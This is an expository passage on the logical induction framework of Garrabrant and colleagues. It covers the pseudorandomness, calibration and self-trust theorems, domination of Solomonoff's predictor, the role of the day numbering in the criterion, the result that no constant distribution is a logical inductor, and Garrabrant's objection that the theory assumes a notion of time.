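When truth and falsehood on a list follow no pattern that a trader could find in time, the best available price is the frequency of true sentences. To make this exact, take an efficiently computable list of sentences, each of which the theory either proves or refutes. Let t<sub>n</sub> be 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem and 0 if it is not. A weighting gives each sentence a number w<sub>n</sub> between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an infinite part of the list. The weights may depend on the market's prices, but only through formulas of the kind that an efficient trader could use for its orders. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if every such weighting satisfies

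$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p.$$

The theorem is that P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches p if no efficient method can select a part of the list where the proportion of true sentences differs from p.

Suppose p is 10%, but the market's price keeps dropping to 7 cents. A trader buys whenever this happens, but never holds more than one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases are themselves a weighting, so in the long run 10% of its shares must pay. A thousand shares at 7 cents cost $70 and, once the frequency is close to 10%, bring in about $100. A bad run early on can lose the trader only a limited amount, because the proportion of winning shares eventually stays close to 10%. From then on, the trader's profit grows without limit.

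The best-known example in the paper is the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7", to which a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% for large n if late digits are hard to predict. That assumption fails for this exact sequence of sentences, because known methods compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n. A program can therefore list, for each n, whichever of "digit n is a 7" and its negation is true. By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches $1 when the sentence is true and zero when it is false.

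The formal version of the example uses digits much further out. Its nth sentence is "Digit number A(n, n) is a 7", where A is the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. In its usual form, A(1, 1) is 3, A(2, 2) is 7 and A(3, 3) is 61, but A(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. The sentences stay short because the position can be written as A(n, n). If no efficient weighting can pick out the 7s among these digits, the price of sentence n on day n approaches 10 cents. Much later, the price of each sentence moves to $1 or zero, as convergence and coherence require. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the digits are unpredictable.

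A related theorem concerns calibration, which means that about 30% of the statements given a probability of 30% are true. If a list of decidable sentences includes infinitely many that the market prices between about 29 and 31 cents on their day, and the proportion of those that are true converges, then it converges to a value between about 29% and 31%.

The proportion of true sentences on a list need not settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list on which one unpredictable digit of pi determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines whether the next ten are all true or all false, another does the same for the next hundred, and so on. Anyone who cannot predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But each new block outweighs all the earlier ones, so the proportion can swing widely forever. After a block of a billion true sentences, even a reasoner who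 priced them sensibly has a terrible record. For lists like this, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes arbitrarily close to the right range again and again.

### Knowledge of its own prices

The market also sets prices for sentences about its own prices. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be an efficiently computable list, and let I<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n lies between a<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub>". The bounds may be fixed or may depend on prices in the way that a trader's orders do. For any efficiently computable margins δ<sub>n</sub> that shrink to zero, there are errors ε<sub>n</sub>, also shrinking to zero, such that

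- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is inside the interval by more than δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>(I<sub>n</sub>) > 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>;
- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is outside the interval by more than δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>(I<sub>n</sub>) < ε<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose φ<sub>n</sub> costs 75 cents on day n, while "φ<sub>n</sub> costs between 70 and 80 cents on day n" sells for 60 cents. A trader may not have time to calculate the market's prices, but its formula can refer to them, so it can buy the second sentence exactly when the first costs between 70 and 80 cents. Every share it buys this way eventually pays $1.

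The theorem gives no guarantee when the price lies within δ<sub>n</sub> of a boundary. This exception allows for the self-referential sentences X<sub>n</sub>, each saying that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. They are closely related to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false".

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>) approaches 50 cents. If the price kept differing from 50 cents by some fixed amount, a trader like the continuous one described earlier, which buys below 50 cents and sells above, would exploit the market. If the sentences used 80 cents instead of 50, the prices would approach 80 cents.

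Each of these sentences is still true or false, depending on whether its price ends up slightly below the threshold. For a threshold of 80 cents, the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, and no efficient trader can find a consistent bias to profit from. The paper compares this to a person whose friend has a brain scanner that reads degrees of belief precisely. The friend asks about the claim "you will assign this claim less than 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If the person grows confident in the claim, they have a reason to doubt it, and vice versa, so they end up very near 80%. Once the day has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate a sentence's exact price and determine whether the sentence is true.

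### Trust in later prices

To state what the market expects of its own later prices, one first needs a price for an uncertain quantity. If X is a number between 0 and 1, such as a future price in dollars, its expected value on day n is

$$E_n(X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}).$$

This is the price of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on. On day 100, if X is 0.704, then 71 of the 100 sentences are true and the bundle pays 71 cents, which is within a cent of X.

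Now let f(n) be some day later than n, given by a rule that takes time polynomial in f(n) to compute. For any efficiently computable list of sentences,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \Bigl( P_n(\phi_n) - E_n\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr) \Bigr) = 0.$$

The market's present price for φ<sub>n</sub> approaches the market's expectation of its price on day f(n). Suppose instead that φ<sub>n</sub> costs 60 cents today, while the bundle that pays its price on day f(n) costs 70. A trader sells the bundle, buys φ<sub>n</sub>, and sells φ<sub>n</sub> again on day f(n). Whatever the later price is, that last sale brings in almost what the trader owes on the bundle, so the trader keeps about 10 cents. The condition on f lets the trader work out in time which sentence it has to sell that day.

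Someone could satisfy this equation while thinking that their opinions will change at random. A stronger theorem, called self-trust, says roughly that

$$P_n\bigl(\phi_n \mid P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p,$$

where the bar means "given that" and the last sign allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Suppose a sentence costs 20 cents today. On the assumption that its price on some given later day will be above 95 cents, the market already values it today at about 95 cents or more. It treats its later price as better informed than its present one.

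The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" by a gradual one. Let S<sub>n</sub> be 0 if the price on day f(n) is at most p<sub>n</sub>, and 1 if it exceeds p<sub>n</sub> by at least a small margin, with a steady rise in between. Let T<sub>n</sub> be 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$E_n(T_n \cdot S_n) \gtrsim p_n \cdot E_n(S_n).$$

The gradual condition is needed because of liar-type sentences. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Assuming the price will be 50 cents or more, φ<sub>n</sub> is certainly false, so it would be a mistake to value it at 50 cents out of deference to the later price. With the gradual condition, the inequality holds because the later price stays so close to 50 cents that both sides approach zero. A logical inductor therefore trusts its later prices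 in general, but can still disagree with them about sentences that refer to those prices.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The prices can also express uncertainty about observations. Suppose the language has additional symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on that don't appear in the axioms, and b<sub>i</sub> means that the ith observation is a 1. The limiting prices then give a probability to every finite string of observations. For example, the probability of the string 011 is the limiting price of "not b<sub>1</sub>, and b<sub>2</sub>, and b<sub>3</sub>".

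Solomonoff's theory of prediction assigns probabilities to the same strings using a universal semimeasure, M. If a computer that can run any program is given coin tosses as its program, M(σ) is the chance that its output begins with the string σ. Strings with short programs get relatively high values. M is called a semimeasure because some programs stop producing output, so the values for the possible continuations of a string can add up to less than the value for the string itself.

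The limiting prices of a logical inductor dominate M, which means that there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string σ,

$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma).$$

The probability of flipping a million 1s in a row with a fair coin is 1/2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. M gives any number of 1s at least some fixed positive probability, because one short program prints 1s forever. By the theorem, the limiting prices do too. The same holds for any pattern that a program can generate, so the limiting prices can learn from observations about as well as Solomonoff's method, apart from a constant factor.

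No constant, however large, makes the reverse inequality hold. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this by considering the consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic that settle every sentence. If M gave these extensions a positive total probability, a computer supplied with coin tosses would have a positive chance of writing one out in full, which is known to be impossible. The limiting prices do give these extensions a positive total probability.

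No program can compute M or the limiting prices. A program can compute each day's prices, but the theorem gives no bound on how far they are from Solomonoff's predictions.

### No guarantee for any particular day

Every theorem above describes what happens as the day number grows without limit. Provability induction guarantees that prices come within a cent of $1 after some day, but it doesn't limit how late that day may be. For single theorems, no program can calculate such days in general, as explained in the discussion of running time.

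The trader that buys theorems at 30 cents illustrates how long the delay could be. If it were tenth on the algorithm's list, it could complete at most 8,777 purchases. It must wait for each theorem to appear before buying the next, and each wait roughly squares the day number. If no other trader exploited the low prices, the market could therefore keep selling such theorems at 30 cents until a day whose number has more than 10<sup>2,600</sup> digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one would exploit the low prices faster.

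Early prices can be anything. If someone changes the prices of a logical inductor on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. The paper's example sets the price of every sentence to zero on day 23. Since the criterion allows any finite loss, the prices could be just as bad on all of the first 10<sup>100</sup> days. Prices are therefore not guaranteed to become more accurate each day.

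The prices on a given day also don't have to be consistent with one another. On day 17, "A and B" might cost 12 cents and B only 1 cent, because the prices don't yet reflect the fact that "A and B" implies B. The usual formula for the probability of A given B divides the first price by the second, which here gives 1,200%, so the paper's definition of conditional probability caps the result at 100%.

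These limits matter most to someone who cares about a single sentence. Levine suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code, where φ could be the claim that the opponent will cooperate. A program could then have a degree of confidence in φ before finding a proof. The theorems guarantee that this confidence converges, and that it would eventually follow efficiently recognizable patterns over a long list of opponents, but not that it is reasonable on the day the program has to choose its move.

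Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty and describe its running time as "abysmal". By their count, it meets twelve of the seventeen requirements they collected, although they designed it to meet only two, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books. They regard this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, but say there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets requirements that it satisfies only in the limit.

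*Logical Induction* also lists limitations of its algorithm. The algorithm has no way to concentrate on a question that somebody needs answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its guarantees also don't cover questions about what would follow if a theorem were false. Before a proof of Fermat's last theorem appeared, the algorithm's prices might give sensible answers about a world where the theorem is false, but nothing proved about logical inductors ensures this.

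"Logical Induction" (2016) proposes that a practical system might be built by choosing a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders, then finding approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods. The paper leaves open whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns, an empirical question that was untested at the time.

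## Where the day number enters the definition

A probability function assigns one number to each statement, and those numbers alone determine whether it obeys the laws of probability. A set of probabilities can obey the laws without ever being revised, even though Bayes' theorem relates earlier probabilities to later ones. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, applies only to an infinite sequence of price lists. No single list can violate it, because changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. The definition therefore includes the day number n, which it uses in several separate ways.

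### One number with five uses

By day 100 in the standard example, the deductive process has output every theorem with a proof of at most 100 characters. A trader with a time limit of n<sup>2</sup> steps has 10,000 steps to produce its order. The formula in the order can use any price from days 1 to 100, but none from day 101. Provability induction, the theorem about lists of theorems, concerns the price of the 100th sentence on the list. The definition of exploitation uses the value of the trader's holdings in every world that is plausible given the theorems released by day 100.

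The day number n indexes the released theorems, limits the traders' computing time, orders the prices, numbers the sentences on a list and marks the stages at which holdings count. These need not all be the same number. *Universal inductors* describes a variant that doesn't need n to index theorems, because its deductive process outputs nothing on any day. A theory enters only when someone asks for the prices conditional on its axioms. The variant still needs n for the other four uses.

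One way to find out how much depends on the numbering is to change it and check whether the criterion still holds.

### The nth sentence on the nth day

Many of the guarantees concern the price of sentence n on day n. If the rows of the reasoner's spreadsheet follow the list, these prices lie on the diagonal. Garrabrant and colleagues call this pairing of sentence and day "a rather arbitrary choice" and show that it matters less than one might expect.

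Suppose a program writes down φ<sub>n</sub>, the nth theorem on a list, in n<sup>3</sup> steps. It can therefore write down φ<sub>2n</sub> in 8n<sup>3</sup> steps, which is still polynomial in n. The even-numbered theorems thus form an efficiently computable list, and by provability induction the price of φ<sub>2n</sub> on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The same is true of the odd-numbered theorems, so the market eventually prices two new theorems near $1 each day. The argument also works for φ<sub>n²</sub>, where the theorem for day 100 is number 10,000.

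Exponential jumps, however, can produce sentences too long to write down in polynomial time. If φ<sub>n</sub> is the sentence "1 + 1 + ... + 1 is even" with 2n ones, then φ<sub>2<sup>n</sup></sub> has 2<sup>n+1</sup> ones, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup> at n = 100. But "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input 2<sup>n</sup>" is short even at n = 100, because 2<sup>100</sup> has only 31 digits. Provability induction does apply to this second list if all its sentences are theorems. A sentence's position on a list matters only because it affects how long the sentence takes to write down.

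Garrabrant and colleagues also prove two theorems about the days after the diagonal. If the limiting prices of the sentences φ<sub>n</sub> approach some efficiently computable sequence of numbers p<sub>n</sub>, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \ \sup_{m \ge n} \bigl| P_m(\phi_n) - p_n \bigr| = 0,$$

where "sup" stands for the largest gap on day n or any later day. For late sentences, then, the price is about right on day n and stays about right from then on. The other theorem covers patterns that no efficient program can compute. Suppose every sentence far enough down the list reaches a price of at least 60 cents on some day from day n onward. Then its price on day n is already close to 60 cents or above. Otherwise, a trader could buy on day n and wait for the higher price.

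### Keeping only some of the days

Now suppose someone publishes an inductor's prices and theorems only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and renumbers those days 1, 2, 3, 4. The new price lists and theorem sets are

$$Q_k = P_{k^2}, \qquad E_k = D_{k^2}.$$

The thinned market is still a logical inductor, but over the thinned deductive process. This is derived from the definitions, by an argument modelled on a published theorem about a sparser set of days.

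If an efficient trader exploited the thinned market, one could build a copy of it that trades on the original market. On day k<sup>2</sup> the copy places the order that the first trader would place on its day k, and it does nothing on other days. If the first trader buys on its day 3 and sells on its day 5, the copy buys on day 9 and sells on day 25. Wherever the first trader's formula uses a price from day j, the copy's formula uses the price from day j<sup>2</sup>. The copy is also efficient, because a number of steps polynomial in k is also polynomial in k<sup>2</sup>.

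On the days in between, the copy holds its shares while the original process keeps releasing theorems. New theorems can only remove plausible worlds, so every value the copy's holdings can have on day 10 or day 15 was already possible on day 9. The two traders therefore have the same set of plausible values, and if one exploits its market, so does the other. No efficient trader exploits the original market, so neither of them exploits its market.

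The published theorem, in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, keeps only the days numbered 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, which are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Even traders whose computing time grows exponentially cannot exploit the resulting market. On the tenth remaining day, a trader allowed 2<sup>n</sup> steps can use 1,024. That day's number in the original market has 309 digits, so an efficient trader there has ample time to copy the exponential-time trader.

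A day therefore has no fixed size. One market's day 100 may be another's day 10,000, and both markets meet the criterion. The converse of the theorem fails, because prices that meet the criterion on days 4, 16, 256 and so on do not constrain the prices on other days, and the full sequence may not even converge.

### Prices that never change

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that every market whose prices are the same every day can be exploited by some efficient trader. This includes a market that always posts the limiting prices of a logical inductor, even though those prices obey the laws of probability and are right about every sentence that the theory settles.

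Suppose again that the language has symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on for observations that the axioms don't mention. There are 1,024 possible strings of ten observations, and exactly one of the corresponding sentences is true. The prices of these sentences must add up to $1, since otherwise a trader could profit from the difference every day. So at least one sentence costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, about a tenth of a cent.

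The trader goes through all such sentences, for strings of every length. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends up to $1 on shares in another sentence. Prices never change, so it always gets its money back and is never down by more than $1. When it reaches the cheap string of ten observations, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. No theorem will ever rule that string out, so in some plausible world the trader is more than $1,000 ahead. For twenty observations, the figure is over $1 million. Its possible gain has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

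The trader never collects any of this money, because it sells the shares the next day for what it paid. But the definition of exploitation counts the value of the trader's holdings in every plausible world on every day. The gains can also all occur in a single world. If one always extends the string with the cheaper of the two possible next observations, the string's price at least halves at every step. In the world where that infinite string is observed, the trader is down $1 on most days and up an enormous amount on a few.

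Peano arithmetic has no spare symbols, so the argument for it requires undecidable sentences that can be true or false in any combination. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* first uses consistency statements for stronger and stronger theories. A commenter points out that some combinations of these are impossible, because a stronger theory's consistency implies a weaker one's, and suggests self-referential sentences instead.

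No program can compute the limiting prices, so they don't meet the definition of a market and could not have been a logical inductor anyway. The result is still odd, because the criterion seems to constrain how prices approach their limit more than the limit itself. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong.

### Spreading the days out

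An argument using the same trader, with small changes, also determines what happens when someone stretches the numbering instead of thinning it. The arguments here are again derived from the definitions.

Take a logical inductor and post each day's prices twice, so that original day k becomes new days 2k − 1 and 2k. Do the same with the theorems. This looks harmless, since the prices and theorems come in the same order as before and a polynomial time limit hardly notices a factor of two. But a trader can buy on the first of the two days and sell on the second at the same price. If p is the price of a sentence in dollars, let it buy

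$$\frac{N}{\max(1,\ N p)}$$

shares, where N grows by one with each purchase. This order changes smoothly with the price, as the rules require, and never costs more than $1. At a price of a tenth of a cent, with N = 1,000, it buys 1,000 shares.

An inductor's prices can be far from their limits on early days, so the trader has to return to each sentence repeatedly. For strings of m observations, some sentence has a limiting price of at most 1/2<sup>m</sup> dollars. The trader eventually reaches it when its price is below twice that and N is at least 2<sup>m</sup>, and buys at least 2<sup>m−1</sup> shares. Since m can be any number, the trader's possible gain has no upper limit, while its loss never exceeds $1. The criterion therefore fails even if every price list is repeated just once.

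On the original market, the trader would have to sell at the next day's price, which may be lower. Its possible gains on the days it bought would be just as large, so only an unlimited total loss on its sales can stop it from exploiting the market. In a real logical inductor, the small day-to-day price movements must therefore cause this loss. Prices converge, but they can't stay unchanged from one day to the next on a regular schedule.

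Stretching the days further also gives traders more time to compute. Suppose original day k fills the new days from 2<sup>k</sup> to 2<sup>k+1</sup> − 1, so that original day 10 lasts from new day 1,024 to new day 2,047. On new day 2<sup>k</sup>, an efficient trader can run for a number of steps polynomial in 2<sup>k</sup>, which is exponential in k.

Let sentence k be "digit number 2<sup>k</sup> of pi is a 7". Known methods calculate this digit in time polynomial in 2<sup>k</sup>, which is too long for an efficient trader on original day k. If no efficient method can pick out the 7s in this list, then by the pseudorandomness theorem the price of sentence k on original day k is about 10 cents. On the stretched market, a trader has time to calculate the digit, so it can buy a share and gain about 90 cents if the digit is a 7, or sell a share and gain about 10 cents if it is not.

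The trader must still wait for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading again, or its possible losses would pile up. Stretching makes the waits much longer. A theorem that the deductive process output on original day 50 now appears on new day 2<sup>50</sup>, roughly a million billion. But every wait still ends, and the trader can detect when it does in the usual way. It never holds more than one unsettled share, never loses on a completed trade, and completes infinitely many trades. It also doesn't use the repeated prices, so small changes to them from day to day would not stop it.

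This example assumes that the digits are hard to predict. We can drop that assumption by using the self-referential sentences X<sub>k</sub>, each true exactly when its own price on day k is below 50 cents. Every logical inductor comes to price X<sub>k</sub> at about 50 cents on day k. Suppose the inductor's program takes f(k) steps to calculate that price. If someone renumbers the days so that original day k begins no earlier than new day f(k), a trader can calculate the price, find out whether X<sub>k</sub> is true, and gain about 50 cents on each trade.

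The day number does not measure how much a market has worked out by that day. For example, *The set of logical inductors is not convex* compares two markets with the same days and the same theorems. The first is any logical inductor. The second runs the standard algorithm against all traders with time polynomial in f(n), so it is also a logical inductor, but a stronger one. The sentences X<sub>n</sub> refer to the first market's prices. On day n, X<sub>n</sub> costs about 50 cents in the first market, but in the second it costs close to $1 if true and close to nothing if false.

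Averaging the two markets gives prices of about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader can then buy the sentences priced near 75 cents, sell those priced near 25, and gain about 25 cents on each trade. The average of two logical inductors is therefore not always a logical inductor, which answers a question from Sam Eisenstat, who also works on the theory.

A market needs more computing time than its traders, and stretching the days removes that advantage. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* gives a similar result about programs that predict a sequence too complex to simulate. In general, no predictor with a given time limit can do as well, up to a constant factor, as every other predictor with the same limit.

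### Two sources of theorems for one theory

The same axioms allow many deductive processes, which release the theorems in different orders. The order doesn't affect the limiting price of a sentence that the theory proves or refutes, because every logical inductor over the theory converges to $1 if the sentence is proved and $0 if it is refuted. The limiting prices of undecidable sentences can differ.

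The results on observations imply that exchanging some pair of the symbols b<sub>i</sub>, say b<sub>3</sub> and b<sub>8</sub>, changes a limiting price. The limiting prices give a positive probability to the endless sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., since a short program generates it. Swapping one of its 0s with one of its 1s gives another sequence, and there are infinitely many such sequences. If exchanging two symbols never changed a limiting price, all these sequences would have the same positive probability, and their total probability would exceed 1.

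Suppose we exchange the names b<sub>3</sub> and b<sub>8</sub> everywhere, in both the theorems and the price lists. Neither symbol appears in the axioms, so the new process still produces theorems of the same theory. The renamed market is also a logical inductor over that theory, because a trader that exploited it could exploit the original by swapping the names in its orders. In the limit, the two markets agree on every decidable sentence but disagree on at least one undecidable sentence.

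*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* notes that the criterion leaves a lot of freedom in general, because one can represent an inductor's prices with different budgets and a very wide choice of traders. It is less clear how far apart two sets of limiting prices can be. *universal inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two of its markets must stay within a constant factor of each other on all strings of observations.

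### Weaker criteria and every possible source

If the failure of constant prices is a defect, one could repair it by changing what counts as exploitation. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to do this. One is to ignore unlimited gains unless they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability under some suitable measure. The buy-and-sell-back trader grows rich in a single world, and that world has no finite description. If a program could list the observations in that world, the limiting prices of their initial strings would stay above some fixed positive level, and the trader could not buy ever larger holdings of them for a dollar.

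The other suggestion is to require that the trader's value go to infinity, which excludes a fortune that lasts only a day. A commenter sketches a trader that would defeat constant prices even under this requirement. It looks for sentences A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>3</sub>, ... such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars, and spends 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars on that conjunction. It gets at least one share each time and spends $1 in total. If a conjunction turns out to cost too much, the trader sells it and all the longer ones for what it paid, then tries a different sentence. In a world where all the sentences it finally settles on are true, it keeps its shares and their total value grows without limit.

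An unpublished weaker criterion does allow constant markets, but its effect depends on whether prices must be good relative to one deductive process or to all of them. If a method that computes each day's prices from the theorems released so far meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original criterion for every deductive process. Eisenstat did most of the work of finding the proof. The theorem is known only from an informal statement made from memory, and it may need further technical conditions.

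Constant prices can't work for every process. Suppose the price of b<sub>1</sub> is always 60 cents. Once a process outputs either b<sub>1</sub> or "not b<sub>1</sub>", a trader can profit from that price every day. These gains are certain in every plausible world and grow steadily, so they count as exploitation under either of the suggested repairs. A constant market can suit a particular process only if someone chose its prices knowing what that process would output. A method that has to work for every process must wait until the process outputs one of the two sentences, and then change its price.

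## Garrabrant's objection that the notion of time is assumed

Renumbering the days shows how much the logical induction criterion depends on them, but it assumes that there are days to renumber. Scott Garrabrant objected to that assumption in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a June 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Asked how he differs from his colleague Abram Demski, Garrabrant replied that they disagree somewhat about time. He thought Demski takes logical induction more seriously than anyone else and builds on it. Garrabrant himself sees a theory stacked on top of time, says "I don't know what time is yet", and wants to "go back and reinvent everything".

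Garrabrant's objection is an informal remark about how two colleagues work. He doesn't identify a theorem that fails or a definition he would change. He also told Filan that he still relies on the theory's idea of combining many partial opinions without requiring any one of them to answer every question.

Garrabrant explained the thinking behind the remark most fully in *Saving Time*, an essay he had published the month before with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He mentions logical induction there only to say that his new framework is about as interesting technically, so applying the essay's argument to logical induction takes some reconstruction.

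### Time as the order of causes

The essay starts from the fact that a reasoner that learns knows more afterwards than before, and has lost some opportunities in the meantime. A theory of learning therefore needs a notion of before and after, and Garrabrant briefly describes time as causality. He is referring to the diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it influences, and so from earlier to later. If rain makes the ground wet and wet ground is slippery, the rain comes first and the slipperiness last, and this order doesn't depend on a clock. Garrabrant thinks that "many models of learning are subtly confused" because they rest on confused notions of time.

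Garrabrant gives little argument for equating time with causality. In a talk from the same month, *Finite Factored Sets*, he uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably and adds that there may be more to say about this philosophically. He has also called Pearl's theory "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein". *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* quotes this remark and reports finding the mathematics in Pearl's book *Causality* but not the connection to time. Defining time as whatever clocks measure doesn't help with the days of logical induction, which have no fixed length, so an account in terms of what depends on what seems worth trying.

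But dependence sometimes seems to run in a circle. Garrabrant's main example is Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor called Omega offers a person two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. Omega has put a large sum in the other, closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and almost nothing if it predicted that the person would take both.

In clock time, Omega fills the box before the person chooses. People who reason that the contents are already settled, so that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever they are, find almost nothing in the closed box, because Omega predicted this reasoning. People who treat their choice as coming before Omega fills the box leave with the large sum. Garrabrant accepts that someone tracking every atom would say that Omega fills the box first. But the same atoms make up an agent, who should not decide as though it were helpless. He suggests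 that there may be several orderings of before and after, one from the agent's point of view and another from that of physics.

Garrabrant explained to Filan that this version of the problem contains no real loop. Omega's prediction and the person's action both depend on a single fact about what the person does. That fact has one position in logical time, which orders things by what depends on what rather than by when they happen. The problem feels circular only because logical and physical time seem to run in opposite directions. A real loop arises if the person can simulate Omega in turn and see the prediction, because the action then depends on the prediction, which depends on the action. A contrary person could take both boxes if they saw a prediction that they would take one, and take one box if they saw a prediction that they would take both, so any prediction they saw would be wrong.

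### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

The second example is a loop that has a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

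When two FairBots meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. If Peano arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it also proves S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". The argument that follows ignores limits on how long the programs search.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.
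2. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, so S is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves S. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant considers saying that the order of causes runs one way relative to one program and the opposite way relative to the other, but he thinks this loop is an important part of what is going on, and he isn't sure which order would belong to which program.

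### Rough descriptions before exact ones

Garrabrant hopes that these loops come from treating a rough description of an event and the event itself as the same thing. If they are separate, the rough description can come first. An agent's rough model of the consequences comes before its choice, which comes before the actual consequences. In Newcomb's problem, a rough model of the action comes before Omega fills the box, and the action in all its detail comes afterwards. For the two FairBots, the proof that they cooperate comes before the complete step-by-step record of either program's run.

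Garrabrant gave Filan a reason why the earlier description has to be rough. A prediction that a person consults while deciding is part of that person's own computation, so the prediction can't contain every step of that computation. Demski's *Logical Time* makes a similar point, so the two are closer on this than the interview suggests. It argues that a predictor that doesn't run the whole computation might be wrong, so the agent it predicts always adds at least a little information, which breaks the loop.

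The remedy does not fit easily into Pearl's diagrams. The summary, whether a person takes one box or two, is a function of the full record of their movements. An arrow from the function's input to its output would put the record first, but the remedy requires the summary to come first. One could instead draw a path from the summary to the record, but someone could then add a second copy of the summary after the record. The two copies carry exactly the same information, so it is unclear what makes one of them the early one. Garrabrant developed factored sets, which a later section examines, partly to deal with this problem.

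The MIRI essay also raises the separate problem of where logical time comes from and how anyone could learn it, which Garrabrant sets aside to concentrate on loops. This problem may matter more for logical induction than loops do, because the theory can already handle some loops. For example, prices and traders' orders depend on each other, and the fixed-point method makes them consistent without putting either first.

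The self-referential sentences about prices below 50 cents even follow Garrabrant's pattern. Anyone who knows the theory can predict that a late sentence's price will be about 50 cents, but has to calculate the exact price to learn whether the sentence is true. The approximate price can be known before the exact one, though the theory doesn't explain what makes one fact earlier than another. Loops alone are therefore a weak reason to reject logical induction.

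### Going down one level

An obvious reply to a demand for an explanation of time is that every theory has to start somewhere. Filan asked Garrabrant what he would be happy to leave unexplained. Garrabrant did not list concepts but answered that he takes one apart when it matters and its pieces do not fit together. He then aims to "go down one more step" and see what is wrong, without necessarily reaching the ultimate parts.

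Garrabrant's own earlier work is an example of this method. In 2020 he developed Cartesian frames, which describe the world as a function of an agent's choice and its environment's, partly to derive time instead of assuming it. He was unsatisfied because the framework treated this function as basic, although it could be broken down further into a relation that gives exactly one result for each pair of inputs, and an assumption that one can change the agent's part and the environment's part independently. Trying to say what that independence consists of led him to factored sets.

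By this standard, leaving something unexplained is not an objection to logical induction. The objection needs an inconsistency, and Garrabrant doesn't specify one in the interview.

### What the objection could be about

The assumed notion of time could be the numbering of the days, which is partly arbitrary, as the thinned market showed. Pricing a theorem near $1 "in time" therefore only means keeping up with a particular numbering. The theorems about logical induction still hold, whatever numbering the market uses. It also seems unlikely that Garrabrant meant the numbering, since choosing one is like choosing between feet and metres, which people can argue about while agreeing on what length is.

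A more serious worry is that the theory treats how long the reasoner has been running as if it were the order of the logical facts. A deductive process can output a long theorem before the simpler ones that mathematicians would use to prove it, or the thousandth digit of pi before the third. The criterion allows any computable order, so the day a theorem appears need not reflect what it depends on.

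The proofs of the theorems about logical inductors require a deductive process to release the right theorems eventually, but not to release each theorem after the facts it rests on. The confusion would arise if someone used the days on which theorems appear to answer a further question, such as what would follow if a certain theorem were false. If they kept everything released before that theorem and allowed everything after it to change, two deductive processes for the same axioms could give different answers, with no basis for choosing between them.

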